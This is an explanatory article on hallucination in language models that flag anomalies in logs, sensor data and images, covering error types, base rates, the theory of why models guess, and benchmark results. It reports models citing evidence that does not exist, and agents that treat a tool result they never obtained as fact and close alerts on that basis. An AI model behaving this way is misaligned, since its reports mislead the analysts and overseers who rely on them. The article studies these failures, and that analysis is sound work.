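# Hallucination in language models used to detect anomalies, and human review as a safeguard

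## What does it mean for a language model to flag an anomaly, and what counts as a hallucination?

Anomaly detection is the search for data points, events or patterns that differ from what is normal for the system being monitored. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, factories to find failing machines, and security teams to find intrusions. For a long time, most anomaly detection relied on fixed rules and statistical detectors. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. These models learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, so they can read a log line and write a sentence about what it means.

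Language models sometimes write fluent but false statements. A monitoring system that relies on them may then flag a normal case as anomalous (a false alarm) or pass an anomaly as normal (a miss). Ordinary detectors make both mistakes without inventing anything, so a wrong verdict doesn't prove that a model hallucinated.

### Anomalies and unfamiliar inputs

Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish anomalies from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They define an anomaly as a subtle deviation within a known class. A cracked bottle on a filling line is an anomaly because it is still a bottle, but not a normal one. An OOD input falls outside the system's known classes. Their example is a dog shown to a system whose only known class is "cat".

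Formally, every test sample comes from one of two distributions, P_in or P_out, and the detector must decide which. For anomalies, P_out differs from P_in by a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. For OOD inputs, the shift is semantic, meaning that the classes themselves differ. An OOD detector must also assign every input it does not reject to one of the known classes.

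The distinction is clearer for photographs than for logs. A software upgrade can produce types of messages that are new to a detector. These messages are OOD inputs, but they may record healthy operation, so a detector that treats everything unfamiliar as faulty is likely to raise false alarms after every upgrade. A familiar message may also be the first sign of a fault if it suddenly appears ten thousand times a minute.

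### Four jobs for a language model

Xu and Ding divide the uses of language models into detection and generation. Generation includes both producing material for other detectors and writing explanations for people. Within detection, screening other detectors' alerts is different enough from reading raw data to count separately, so there are four jobs in total.

The most direct way for a language model to flag an anomaly is to judge the raw data. In *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection*, Patel (2026) prompted GPT-4 and other models to act as a system reliability engineer and classify log sequences as normal or anomalous. Data other than text may first need to be converted to text. In one video system that Xu and Ding describe, a captioning model describes each frame, and a language model scores a summary of those captions. The language model never receives the video, so a mistake in a caption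 reaches it as if it were a fact.

A second job is alert triage, which means deciding whether to close each alert from another detector as harmless, usually with no further look, or escalate it to a human analyst. In a large organisation, these analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its systems for attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built such a triage stage in a simulated computing fleet. The model receives an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some context about the people and machines involved. It returns a verdict, a confidence score and the identifiers of the events it relies on. In the basic version, a verdict of "benign" with confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert, and a less confident "benign" leaves it open. This is a simple form of deferral, a rule by which the model hands a case to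 a person instead of deciding it.

Language models can also write the labels or descriptions that another detector uses. Dai, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked a model to list the visual features that distinguish each known class in a photograph. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches text, then compared each photograph with those lists, and a photograph that matched no class well counted as out-of-distribution. The list for "hen" wrongly included a "featherless head". Such an error is easy to overlook because the model makes it before any photograph is examined, and it remains in the list for every later comparison.

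The last job is explaining a flag raised by another system. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) left the decision to conventional detectors on industrial sensor channels. The detectors determine whether an odd reading reflects a real change in the process, a failing instrument or data corrupted on the way to the screen, or return "undetermined". A language model then writes two or three sentences explaining the result to the operator. The model cannot change the verdict, but it can give a bad reason for it. A fluent reason may discourage checking, because people tend to accept a machine's verdict against evidence they could have checked (automation bias).

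### One log entry, from prompt to verdict

A line from a supercomputer's log, stamped shortly after midnight on 4 June 2005, reads `ciod: failed to read message prefix on control stream`, followed by a network address. LogPrompt, a system that Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Online Log Analysis Using Large Language Models with Prompt Strategies*, built on ChatGPT, would process it in these steps:

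1. A conventional program replaces the variable part, here the address, with a wildcard. What remains is a template, and LogPrompt groups templates into sessions of 100.
2. LogPrompt assembles a prompt. It opens with an instruction to sort the entries into normal and abnormal. Rules follow: treat invalid values and missing information as normal, and mark an entry abnormal only when its text states an alert outright, with words such as "error" or "interrupt".
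3. The numbered entries come next, and then a required answer format, "x-y" for each entry, where x is the verdict and y is the reason.
4. ChatGPT writes its answer piece by piece. A valid answer for this entry might be "(1) abnormal-the system failed to read a message from the control stream".
5. Software extracts the verdict. If the format is wrong, LogPrompt sends the query again, which Liu and colleagues needed to do for fewer than 1% of queries.
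6. The session counts as anomalous if any entry in it carries the tag "abnormal".

Xu and Ding write the general pattern as X̂ = Template(X, P), followed by Ỹ = Parse(f(X̂)), where X is the data, P is the instruction, f is the language model and Ỹ is the extracted verdict.

The format check tests only the form of an answer, so a well-formed answer with an invented reason passes. The model also writes its verdict before its reason, so the reason may not accurately explain how the model reached the verdict, and a correct verdict can come with a false reason.

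### What counts as a hallucination

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as content that is fluent and grammatical but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. In anomaly detection, the most important evidence is the data being examined, so a hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported by the model's input.

Alansari and Luqman also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not contain. An extrinsic addition may be true. This makes the boundary a little awkward in anomaly detection, since background knowledge is much of the reason for using a language model. A sensible boundary is between general facts and claims about the case at hand. A model may properly state that a network fault can cause a failed read, but the claim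 that the network failed that night needs a record in the input.

Researchers have raised concerns about hallucination since around the time of the first experiments. In work first posted in August 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that ChatGPT with a simple prompt often flagged logs on the basis of "hallucinatory content". That October, Dai and colleagues blamed hallucinated descriptions for harming out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In an early review of the field, *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (February 2024), Su, Jin and colleagues listed hallucination among the main obstacles to using these models, alongside problems such as dependence on historical data and computing cost. They warned of "plausible yet entirely fabricated data points or trends" but did not estimate how often these occur.

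### Three ways to be wrong

An error by a language model in this work can take one of three forms, and the log entry above can illustrate each.

Fabricated evidence is a hallucination in which the model cites a log line, reading, alert or visual detail that does not exist. For example, the model might justify its flag by citing a disk error one minute earlier when the prompt contains no such line. Anyone who has the input can catch the fabrication by searching for the cited evidence.

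An unsupported inference starts from real evidence and goes further than the evidence allows. The model might quote the failed read correctly and conclude that an intruder cut the connection. Searching the input for the quoted line will not reveal the error, because the line is there; a reviewer has to know what such a line is evidence of. In the best-known early case, Liu and colleagues found that the string 0x00000000 led ChatGPT to report an invalid memory access. The string was in the log, but it did not support that conclusion. They responded with their rule about treating invalid values as normal, but under that rule a log whose only sign of trouble is a bad value will pass as normal.

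An ordinary classification error involves no invention. Suppose the failed read does mark a fault, but the model tags it normal, correctly noting that the text contains neither "error" nor "interrupt". The label is wrong even though the stated reason is true, and detecting the mistake requires knowing what really happened.

When the model returns only a label, the three are hard to tell apart from the output. Alansari and Luqman note that models hallucinate less often when they select from fixed options than when they write open-ended text. By that reasoning, hallucination should be less common in the "x" of LogPrompt's answer, which is a fixed choice, than in the "y", which is open-ended.

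Klymenko's study comes unusually close to measuring the three separately, and their frequencies differ widely. Across 1,300 explanations from four models, a mechanical check found no number that was absent from the supplied facts. In a sample of 50 explanations that had passed all the checks, Klymenko judged that 5 contained a claim the evidence did not support; 3 of these described growing noise in a signal as a bias. When the models had to name the cause themselves from the same evidence, they were right in 47–59% of incidents, while the detectors were right in 90%.

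The result of zero should be read with some caution. The prompt told the models to use only numbers from the facts, and fewer than a third of the accepted explanations quoted a measurement from the evidence. A model that writes only "the instrument is failing" has little opportunity to fabricate. The check also doesn't test whether a number is used correctly. Two explanations in the rated sample took a real number, the 40 seconds between the first trigger and the decision, and wrongly gave it as the duration of a stuck reading. Klymenko was also the only rater, and the incidents came from a simulation.

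### The share that nobody counts

Most studies do not attempt this separation. They report precision (the share of flags that are real anomalies), recall (the share of real anomalies that the system flags), and F1 (the harmonic mean of the two). These scores measure how often verdicts are wrong, but do not show what caused the errors.

Patel reports F1 scores on four public log collections and analyzes failures. The analysis of language models covers inconsistent answers to the same input and trouble with unusual numerical values, but doesn't count cases of invented evidence. Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring hallucination by having six experienced practitioners rate 200 outputs for usefulness and readability. But they left incorrectly predicted logs out of the sample, so the practitioners didn't rate the reasons given for wrong verdicts, the first place one would look for hallucinations.

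For newer generative models, the share of false alarms and missed anomalies that stems from hallucination is often unknown, and older studies cannot be used to estimate it. Nearly all the anomaly-detection studies that Su and colleagues tabulate used BERT, an earlier type of language model that turns text into numerical representations for a classifier and writes no free text. Such a system can misclassify a log, but it cannot cite a line that does not exist.

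### Why rare anomalies make small error rates matter

The base rate, the share of all cases that are real anomalies, strongly affects what any error rate means in practice. Suppose a system processes 100,000 events, of which 10 are real anomalies. Its recall is 90%, so it finds 9 of them. Its false-positive rate, the share of normal events that it flags, is 1%, so it also raises about 1,000 false alarms from the 99,990 normal events. Precision is 9 out of roughly 1,009, or 0.9%. An analyst who opens these flags at random will review about 112 for each real anomaly.

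Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show this. The system just described is 99% accurate, but a system that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. For this reason, Su and colleagues caution against using accuracy when anomalies are rare.

In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b, precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). Public benchmarks contain far more anomalies than the example above. Su and colleagues put the share at 7.34% of messages for logs from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer and 2.93% of log blocks for the Hadoop file system (HDFS). The same hypothetical detector would perform very differently at those rates:

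| Setting | Base rate | True alarms per 100,000 cases | False alarms per 100,000 cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene/L logs | 7.34% | 6,606 | 927 | 88% |
| HDFS logs | 2.93% | 2,637 | 971 | 73% |
| Worked example | 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of precision where anomalies are much rarer. A model that hallucinated a reason to flag one in every thousand normal events would look very reliable in a test of a few hundred cases. Over 100,000 events, those hallucinations alone would produce about 100 false alarms, compared with 9 true ones.

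The 1% false-positive rate in the example is plausible. Canale's simulated fleet generates about 415,000 events a day, and simple signature rules, which match each event against known bad patterns, raise 4,640 false positives a day, or about one for every 90 events. Canale's main comparisons allow the analysts ten false positives a day.

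## How does a fabricated output turn into a false alarm or a missed anomaly?

A fabrication affects a monitoring system when it changes a verdict or keeps someone from correcting one. An invented sign of trouble causes a false alarm in a normal case, while an invented reassurance causes the system to miss an anomaly. Some fabrications don't change the verdict. For example, a model that reports two disk errors when the log has one still flags the disk correctly.

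### Six routes to a wrong verdict

In the simplest case, the model invents a log line or reading. Suppose an employee signs in to a server at 02:14, and a model reviewing the log reports six failed attempts just before. The log contains no failed attempts, so when the model flags a password attack, it raises a false alarm. If someone really is guessing passwords, the model might invent a notice of a security test and miss the attack by classifying it as normal.

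A model can also misread a real value. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026), a study of how language models diagnose cloud failures, gives two examples of this, reversing the direction of a measurement and confusing a counter with a gauge. A counter adds up events since the machine started, while a gauge shows a current level. A model that mistakes a year's total of 48,000 network errors for the current rate will raise a false alarm. If it reads "3% free" as "3% used", it will miss a disk that is about to fill up.

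A model may read every value correctly and still assert a cause that nothing in the data supports. *Five Whys as an Epistemic-Honesty Scaffold for Multi-Agent LLM Analysis* (Ochi and Uchiyama, 2026) describes this problem in industrial sensor data. When the true cause lies outside the recorded signal, systems built from several language models tend to report a mechanism confidently anyway, giving the engineer a false root cause. The asserted cause often determines whether the model flags an anomaly. If a failing bearing makes a motor vibrate more, and the model attributes the vibration to a heavier load with no load data in the input, it treats the vibration as normal and misses the fault. Blaming the wrong component can produce a false alarm and a missed anomaly at once. If a website times out because its database has stalled, a model that blames the web server raises an alarm about a healthy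 machine and misses the faulty one.

The fourth route exists only for agents, meaning language models that can call tools such as a log search. An agent may plan a search, never run it, and then reason from the result it expected. For example, it might write that a suspicious account has no other logins that week and close the alert, although it never looked. If the account had signed in from two continents, the agent has missed an anomaly. (A search that does run can mislead too, if the model takes an empty result as proof of safety.)

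In image systems, an invented description can shift the detector's score. An ordinary hen is a poor match for the invented "featherless head" from Dai and colleagues' study, so its score falls and the detector may reject it as unfamiliar. Invented outlier labels can also lower the score. Some detectors ask a language model to name possible unfamiliar classes, then compute how much of a photograph's total similarity belongs to the known classes. Suppose a hen has a similarity weight of 6 with the known labels and 2 with the outlier labels. Its score is 6/8, or 0.75, which passes a threshold of 0.7. If the model adds a made-up outlier label, "crested farm bird", that also matches the hen with a weight of 2, the score drops to 6/10 and the detector raises a false alarm. An invented description that is too broad, such as "has feathers" for hens, can cause a missed anomaly by letting a duck pass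 as a hen. The detector outputs only a number, so a reviewer has no false sentence to find in its output.

Finally, a model can attach a fluent explanation to a verdict that was already wrong. Suppose it labels a slow theft of data as normal and says the traffic matches the nightly backup, when no backup ran. The invented backup may not have caused the mistake, but it gives the analyst a reason to stop looking, so the anomaly stays missed. An invented explanation for a false alarm can send the analyst to investigate an attack that never happened.

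### Why models guess

Many of these errors begin when a model lacks a fact and writes a plausible answer instead of "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes this to how developers train and score models. As a demonstration, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

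Their argument starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They prove that this stage leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true. The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter: take the probability that it assigns to a statement, and call the statement valid if the probability exceeds a cutoff. A model that makes many sorting mistakes must then also put a good deal of probability on false statements. The exact result is

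err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes something false, and err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is its error rate when it sorts statements into valid ones and errors, on a test with half of each. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and the cutoff is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability of the statements above the cutoff under the model and in the training text.

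Both subtracted terms are usually small. A question about someone's birthday has one correct answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. Pretraining also pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score simply by rescaling its probabilities. The sorting error remains, and it is large when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, where nobody can work out one person's from other people's.

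Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. After pretraining, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

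Much of the knowledge that monitoring requires is arbitrary in this way. For example, the meaning of a fault code on one factory's controller follows no general rule and may appear in the training text once or never. The theorem doesn't directly cover claims about events in last night's log, which the training text couldn't have contained. But a model asked about those events can likewise either produce a plausible answer or abstain.

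The second half of the argument concerns post-training, when developers refine the model, often to reduce hallucinations. Most benchmarks work against that aim because they award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, and developers who select for high scores will tend to choose the one that guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

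*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence target, t, in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. The paper argues for using this scoring in the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence beside them. A version of the argument later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

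Anomaly detection has similar incentives. Precision, recall and F1 count verdicts of "normal" and "anomalous", and usually have no category for "cannot tell". LogPrompt's answer format also requires a verdict for every log entry.

### Objections to the guessing argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that a language model guesses. It argues that a model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, because it only computes the next piece of text. On this view, incentives can change the style of the text but not whether the model produces any. The paper describes the mechanism correctly, but this doesn't refute the idea that models guess, because "I don't know" is also a piece of text that training can make more or less likely.

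For that training to help, the model needs some internal signal of when its answer is unreliable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have one, since their confidence is reasonably accurate on multiple-choice and true/false questions. Post-training may damage this signal. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. This matters for any triage rule, such as Canale's, that closes alerts when the model's stated confidence is high enough.

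*The System Hallucination Scale* also describes other researchers' proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and returned "I don't know" for everything else. They disagree partly because the impossibility proof counts any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when an answer exists. The OpenAI definition is more useful for monitoring, since an alert marked "cannot tell" can go to a person.

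A more serious limitation is that the argument is theoretical. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, missing knowledge and the reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them empirically. Human ratings are also a source of pressure, alongside benchmarks. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and reward models trained on those ratings learn the same preference. Changing the benchmarks alone would leave that pressure in place.

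Guessing also doesn't explain every error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. They attribute this to a poor model, not to missing facts, because the word reaches the model in chunks such as "D/EEP/SEE/K" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, counts correctly. Models may misread log values for a similar reason, and rewarding "I don't know" would do little for a model that is confident in its misreading. Kalai and colleagues also note that models often err on inputs unlike their training data, and such inputs are common in anomaly detection.

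### What goes wrong when models diagnose failures

Riddell and colleagues provide the most detailed count of these errors in a monitoring task. In their study, conventional methods had already found the anomalies, and the models had to identify the fault behind them. The results therefore describe diagnosis and can't be read as rates of false alarms or missed anomalies.

The data came from two test applications made of many small connected services. One had 152 recorded faults among 24 components, and the other had 148 among 60. For each fault, the researchers turned the raw data into alerts by keeping error messages and rare log lines, flagging measurements more than three standard deviations from the mean, and running a standard outlier detector on the calls between services. The model received these alerts and had access to a map of the system's components and their connections. It had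 to return three ranked hypotheses, each with a faulty component, a type of fault, a path by which the fault spread, and a justification.

Six open models took part, ranging from 3 billion to 104 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, two sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3.3, Command R+ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They worked in up to three ways:

- In the "straight-shot" workflow, the model received everything at once and answered in a single pass.
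- In ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and calling tools to explore the map.
- In Plan-and-Execute, it first wrote a plan and then carried it out with tools, revising the plan as it went.

DeepSeek-R1 could not call tools, so it ran only in the straight-shot workflow. Altogether the researchers ran 48,000 simulated failure scenarios, which took 228 days of computing time.

Accuracy was low. For the best model, the larger Qwen 3, one of its three hypotheses had both the right component and the right fault type for 36% of faults in the smaller system and 9% in the larger one. Random guessing would achieve 6% and 0.4%. Tools rarely improved these figures. Removing the alerts about calls between services often improved accuracy, apparently because the models had focused on those alerts and missed other connections.

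To find out how the reasoning failed, Riddell and colleagues read 170 outputs over several rounds and listed 16 kinds of failure. GPT-5 then judged which of these appeared in each of 3,073 traces, the records of a model's reasoning and tool calls. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the judged traces and reported very high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect). The table gives the share of traces with each kind of failure.

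| Failure | What the model did | Straight-shot | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential insufficiency | Relied on evidence too weak for the claim | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| Spurious causal attribution | Asserted a cause that neither alerts nor map supported | 84% | 73% | 60% |
| Fabricated evidence | Cited an alert, log, measurement or trace that did not exist | 52% | 44% | 45% |
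| Unjustified instance specificity | Blamed one copy of a service without evidence singling it out | 38% | 29% | 24% |
| Metric interpretation error | Misread what a measurement meant | 31% | 28% | 30% |
| Arbitrary evidence selection | Picked evidence unsystematically | 28% | 36% | 34% |
| Temporal misordering | Put an effect before its cause | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| Internal contradiction | Made statements that conflict | 15% | 15% | 28% |
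| Confused provenance | Blamed the component that showed the symptom | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| Invalid inference pattern | Committed a logical fallacy | 12% | 21% | 20% |
| Arithmetic or aggregation error | Miscalculated | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Anchoring bias | Settled on one hypothesis too early | 4% | 24% | 18% |
| Excessive speculation | Speculated at length or in circles | under 1% | 22% | 21% |
| Failure to update belief | Kept a claim that later evidence contradicted | under 1% | 5% | 13% |
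| Repetition or failure to resume | Repeated steps without progress | 0% | 25% | 26% |
| Simulation or role confusion | Treated an assumed tool result as fact | 0% | 7% | 6% |

About half of Riddell and colleagues' traces contained fabricated evidence, whereas Klymenko's check found no invented numbers. But the tasks were very different. Klymenko's models only had to explain a finished verdict, while Riddell and colleagues' models had to find the cause themselves and always supply three hypotheses. The judge also flagged a trace if any of the three contained a fabrication. The researchers noticed that models often "reached" for a second or third hypothesis because the task required it.

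Tools reduced fabrication only modestly, and they introduced failures that rarely occur in a single pass. For example, the smaller Qwen 3 often did not use them. Under ReAct, it explored the map in only 23% of runs, compared with about 95% on average for the other models. In the smaller system, it gave a path that existed on the map for only 2% of faults, compared with 24% when it had the whole map in its prompt.

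The failures most closely linked to wrong diagnoses were anchoring, repetition, arbitrary evidence selection and failure to update beliefs. When one of these was present, the chance of a correct answer was at least 15 percentage points lower, and at least 45% lower in relative terms. When the model assumed a tool result, the share of valid paths was at least 29 percentage points lower. Fabricated evidence was common, but it was not among the strongest predictors of a wrong component or fault type.

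That doesn't show fabrication is harmless, because a run counted as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, so a fabrication in one could sit beside a correct answer in another. This scoring also made two failures, confused provenance and evidential insufficiency, appear to improve accuracy. The figures are also associations, and a hard case may cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. Still, they suggest that a correct diagnosis does little to show that the model's stated evidence is real. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

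### Plausible causes that score well

Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested diagnosis from written reports instead of alerts in *CloudIR-Bench*. They collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed sentences that revealed the cause or the fix. Eight models had to state the root cause from the title and a short summary.

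The researchers classified 375 root causes by hand, 125 from each of three models: GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1. Only 99 (26.4%) were correct, and just 7 of those matched the engineers' account precisely. Of the 276 failures, they classed 84 as hallucinations, 73 as reasoning errors and 103 as "other". GPT-4.1 had the most hallucinations, 36 of its 91 failures. Proposed fixes were correct about as often (25.9%), but hallucinations were much more common among the failed fixes, at 177 of 278.

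In the remaining 16 failures, the model declined to name a cause. The three models therefore named a cause in 359 of 375 attempts, although a short summary with the cause removed will often contain too little information to identify it. These results look very different under the different scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues discuss. If only correct answers count, the 359 answers earn 99 points, and declining every time would earn none. If each wrong answer also lost a point, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, the 359 answers would total −161, much worse than the zero earned by declining every time.

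The automatic metrics that researchers commonly use for this task can also give a plausible wrong answer a high score. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with the engineers' account, and BERTScore compares the two texts' meanings using numerical representations of their words. Tran and colleagues give an example from July 2022, when Google customers could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the system that distributes traffic among servers. The model attributed the problem to a failure in the file upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database", and this wrong answer scored relatively well.

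Descriptions of root causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the visible effect and B is the cause. The incident summary already describes A, so a model can match many of the words in the correct answer by repeating A, then add a believable B. Across eight models and five companies, the average BERTScore for the top-ranked root cause was between 77 and 82 out of 100, even though about three-quarters of the causes checked by hand were wrong. A team that chose a model by these scores could easily choose one that restates symptoms well but makes up the cause.

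## How accurate are language models at finding anomalies in raw data?

In the diagnosis experiments above, conventional tools had already found the anomalies. When language models have to find anomalies in raw data themselves, their accuracy depends heavily on the type of data. They can beat trained detectors on readings from a single sensor, and in one small study they spotted far more suspicious logins than standard security tools. But they do little better than guessing on telemetry from many sensors, and they do much worse than human inspectors and specialised detectors on photographs of factory products.

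Most of these studies scored only the verdicts, so their errors can't be put down to hallucination.

### Two methods for time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a temperature reading every half second. Software prepares one for a prompt by rescaling the readings to whole numbers, cutting the sequence into windows and writing the digits as text. SigLLM, a framework that Alnegheimish and colleagues introduced in 2024, then uses a language model in one of two ways.

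The direct method is to ask the model for the positions of any anomalies. Given "52 51 53 52 97 52 51", the model should answer that the fifth value is anomalous.

In the forecasting method, the model continues the sequence, and software compares the forecast with what the sensor then records. If the model predicts 52 and the sensor reads 97, the software flags the reading because the gap is large. The model never judges whether a reading is anomalous, so a false alarm may simply mean that it forecast a normal reading badly.

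Forecasting worked far better than direct questioning in the SigLLM experiments, but it can still miss anomalies. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) points out that a capable enough model may forecast an anomaly as accurately as normal data. For example, if a sensor freezes at 52, then given a run of 52s, the model predicts another, so the error is zero and the software flags nothing.

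### Spacecraft telemetry

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) tests both methods on simulated readings from a spacecraft's star sensors and gyroscopes. The injected faults were a frozen reading, a constant offset and an error that changes over time. The paper compares two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which were given no examples, with three detectors trained on normal telemetry. The table shows average F1 scores; the main results do not give precision and recall separately.

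| Detector | One variable | Many variables, fault in a backup sensor | Many variables, fault in a sensor that steers the craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3, direct | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3, forecasting | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3, forecasting | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Sub-Adjacent (trained) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| TFMAE (trained) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
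| GCAD (trained, forecasting) | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

When the two language models used forecasting, both beat all three trained detectors on data with one variable, but GCAD was far ahead on data with many variables. Half of the test readings were anomalous, so a detector that flagged every reading would have an F1 of about 0.67. Neither language model reached that on average with many variables.

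The results also fit the weakness at detecting frozen sensors. On data with one variable, Qwen3's forecasting scored 0.97 on errors that changed over time but only 0.51 on frozen readings. GCAD scored zero on the frozen readings. The direct method raised Qwen3's score on them to 0.78, perhaps because a long run of identical values is easy to notice when the model is asked whether anything looks wrong.

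Operators usually care more about whether a stretch of telemetry needs attention than about each reading, so Liu and colleagues also measured how often the models gave the right verdict on a whole window. Forecasting with one variable was right about 70% of the time. In every other setting, accuracy was between 41% and 57%, close to chance. With many variables, the longest unbroken alarm covered on average at most 9% of an anomaly, so an operator would see brief, scattered warnings during a continuous fault.

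The researchers examined the outputs and attributed the drop mainly to models mistaking normal fluctuations in other variables for anomalies. In these false alarms, the models misjudged fluctuations that were in the data rather than inventing them.

They also replayed a real incident from July 2022, when a gyroscope fault led to structural damage on a satellite. Using forecasting, Qwen3 detected the fault promptly, but it had also raised two false alarms, lasting 37 and 19 seconds, in the 1,000 seconds before the fault began. Adding an example of normal data to the prompt removed both, but using the most similar stretch of past normal data instead produced a false alarm of more than four minutes. This is a single incident, but it shows how much the false-alarm rate can depend on the prompt.

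### Over-flagging and under-flagging

Two models can have similar F1 scores even if one raises many false alarms and the other misses many anomalies. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Golchin, Rekabdar and Justo, 2026) reports precision and recall separately, and the models differ widely. Each language model reads 25 consecutive measurements and returns a severity score from 0 to 1. The scores help train a separate, smaller detector by reinforcement learning, and that detector makes the final decision.

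The detector earns 5 points for catching an anomaly and 1 for passing a normal reading. It loses 5 for a missed anomaly and 1 for a false alarm. The severity score Φ adjusts this reward r as follows:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current window, s′ is the next one, and γ discounts future rewards. The researchers tested the result on web traffic from Yahoo, where 1.76% of readings are anomalous, and on the Server Machine Dataset (SMD), which has 38 measurements per machine and 4.16% anomalies. CARLA, the strongest conventional detector in the comparison, uses no language model.

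| Language model used in training | Yahoo precision | Yahoo recall | SMD precision | SMD recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7% | 91% | 54% | 41% |
| Phi-2 | 67% | 48% | 85% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 96% | 38% | 87% |
| None (CARLA) | 57% | 98% | 43% | 64% |

On the Yahoo data, the detector trained with GPT-3.5 raised about 12 false alarms for every anomaly it caught. Golchin and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5 giving high severity scores to ordinary peaks. The detector trained with Phi-2 flagged far fewer points and missed over half of the anomalies.

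These habits can change with the data. On the server data, the GPT-3.5 version had the opposite problem and missed 59% of anomalies. The reward also favours flagging. If the probability of an anomaly is p, flagging scores an average of 5p − (1 − p) points and passing scores (1 − p) − 5p, so flagging is the better choice whenever p is above one in six. In theory, the severity term doesn't change which policy is best, so the differences between the models probably reflect how training went in practice. All three models are also small or old.

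### Logs

There is much more research on logs, but it rarely separates false alarms from missed anomalies. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviewed 145 papers on log analysis published between 2020 and 2025. Its tables list about 70 studies under anomaly detection, most with only an F1 score and just one with both precision and recall. A detector with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1, 72%, as one with 60% precision and 90% recall, although the first misses four times as many anomalies.

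F1 scores from different studies are hard to compare. Most studies use the same few public collections, especially HDFS and BGL (the Blue Gene/L logs), but they divide the logs differently. If 1% of lines are anomalous and scattered at random, about 63% of 100-line windows contain at least one anomalous line. Counting all of those windows as anomalous makes a high score much easier to get. Studies also differ in their prompts, their model versions and how they clean the logs. Ma and colleagues conclude that pooling the results into a ranking would be misleading.

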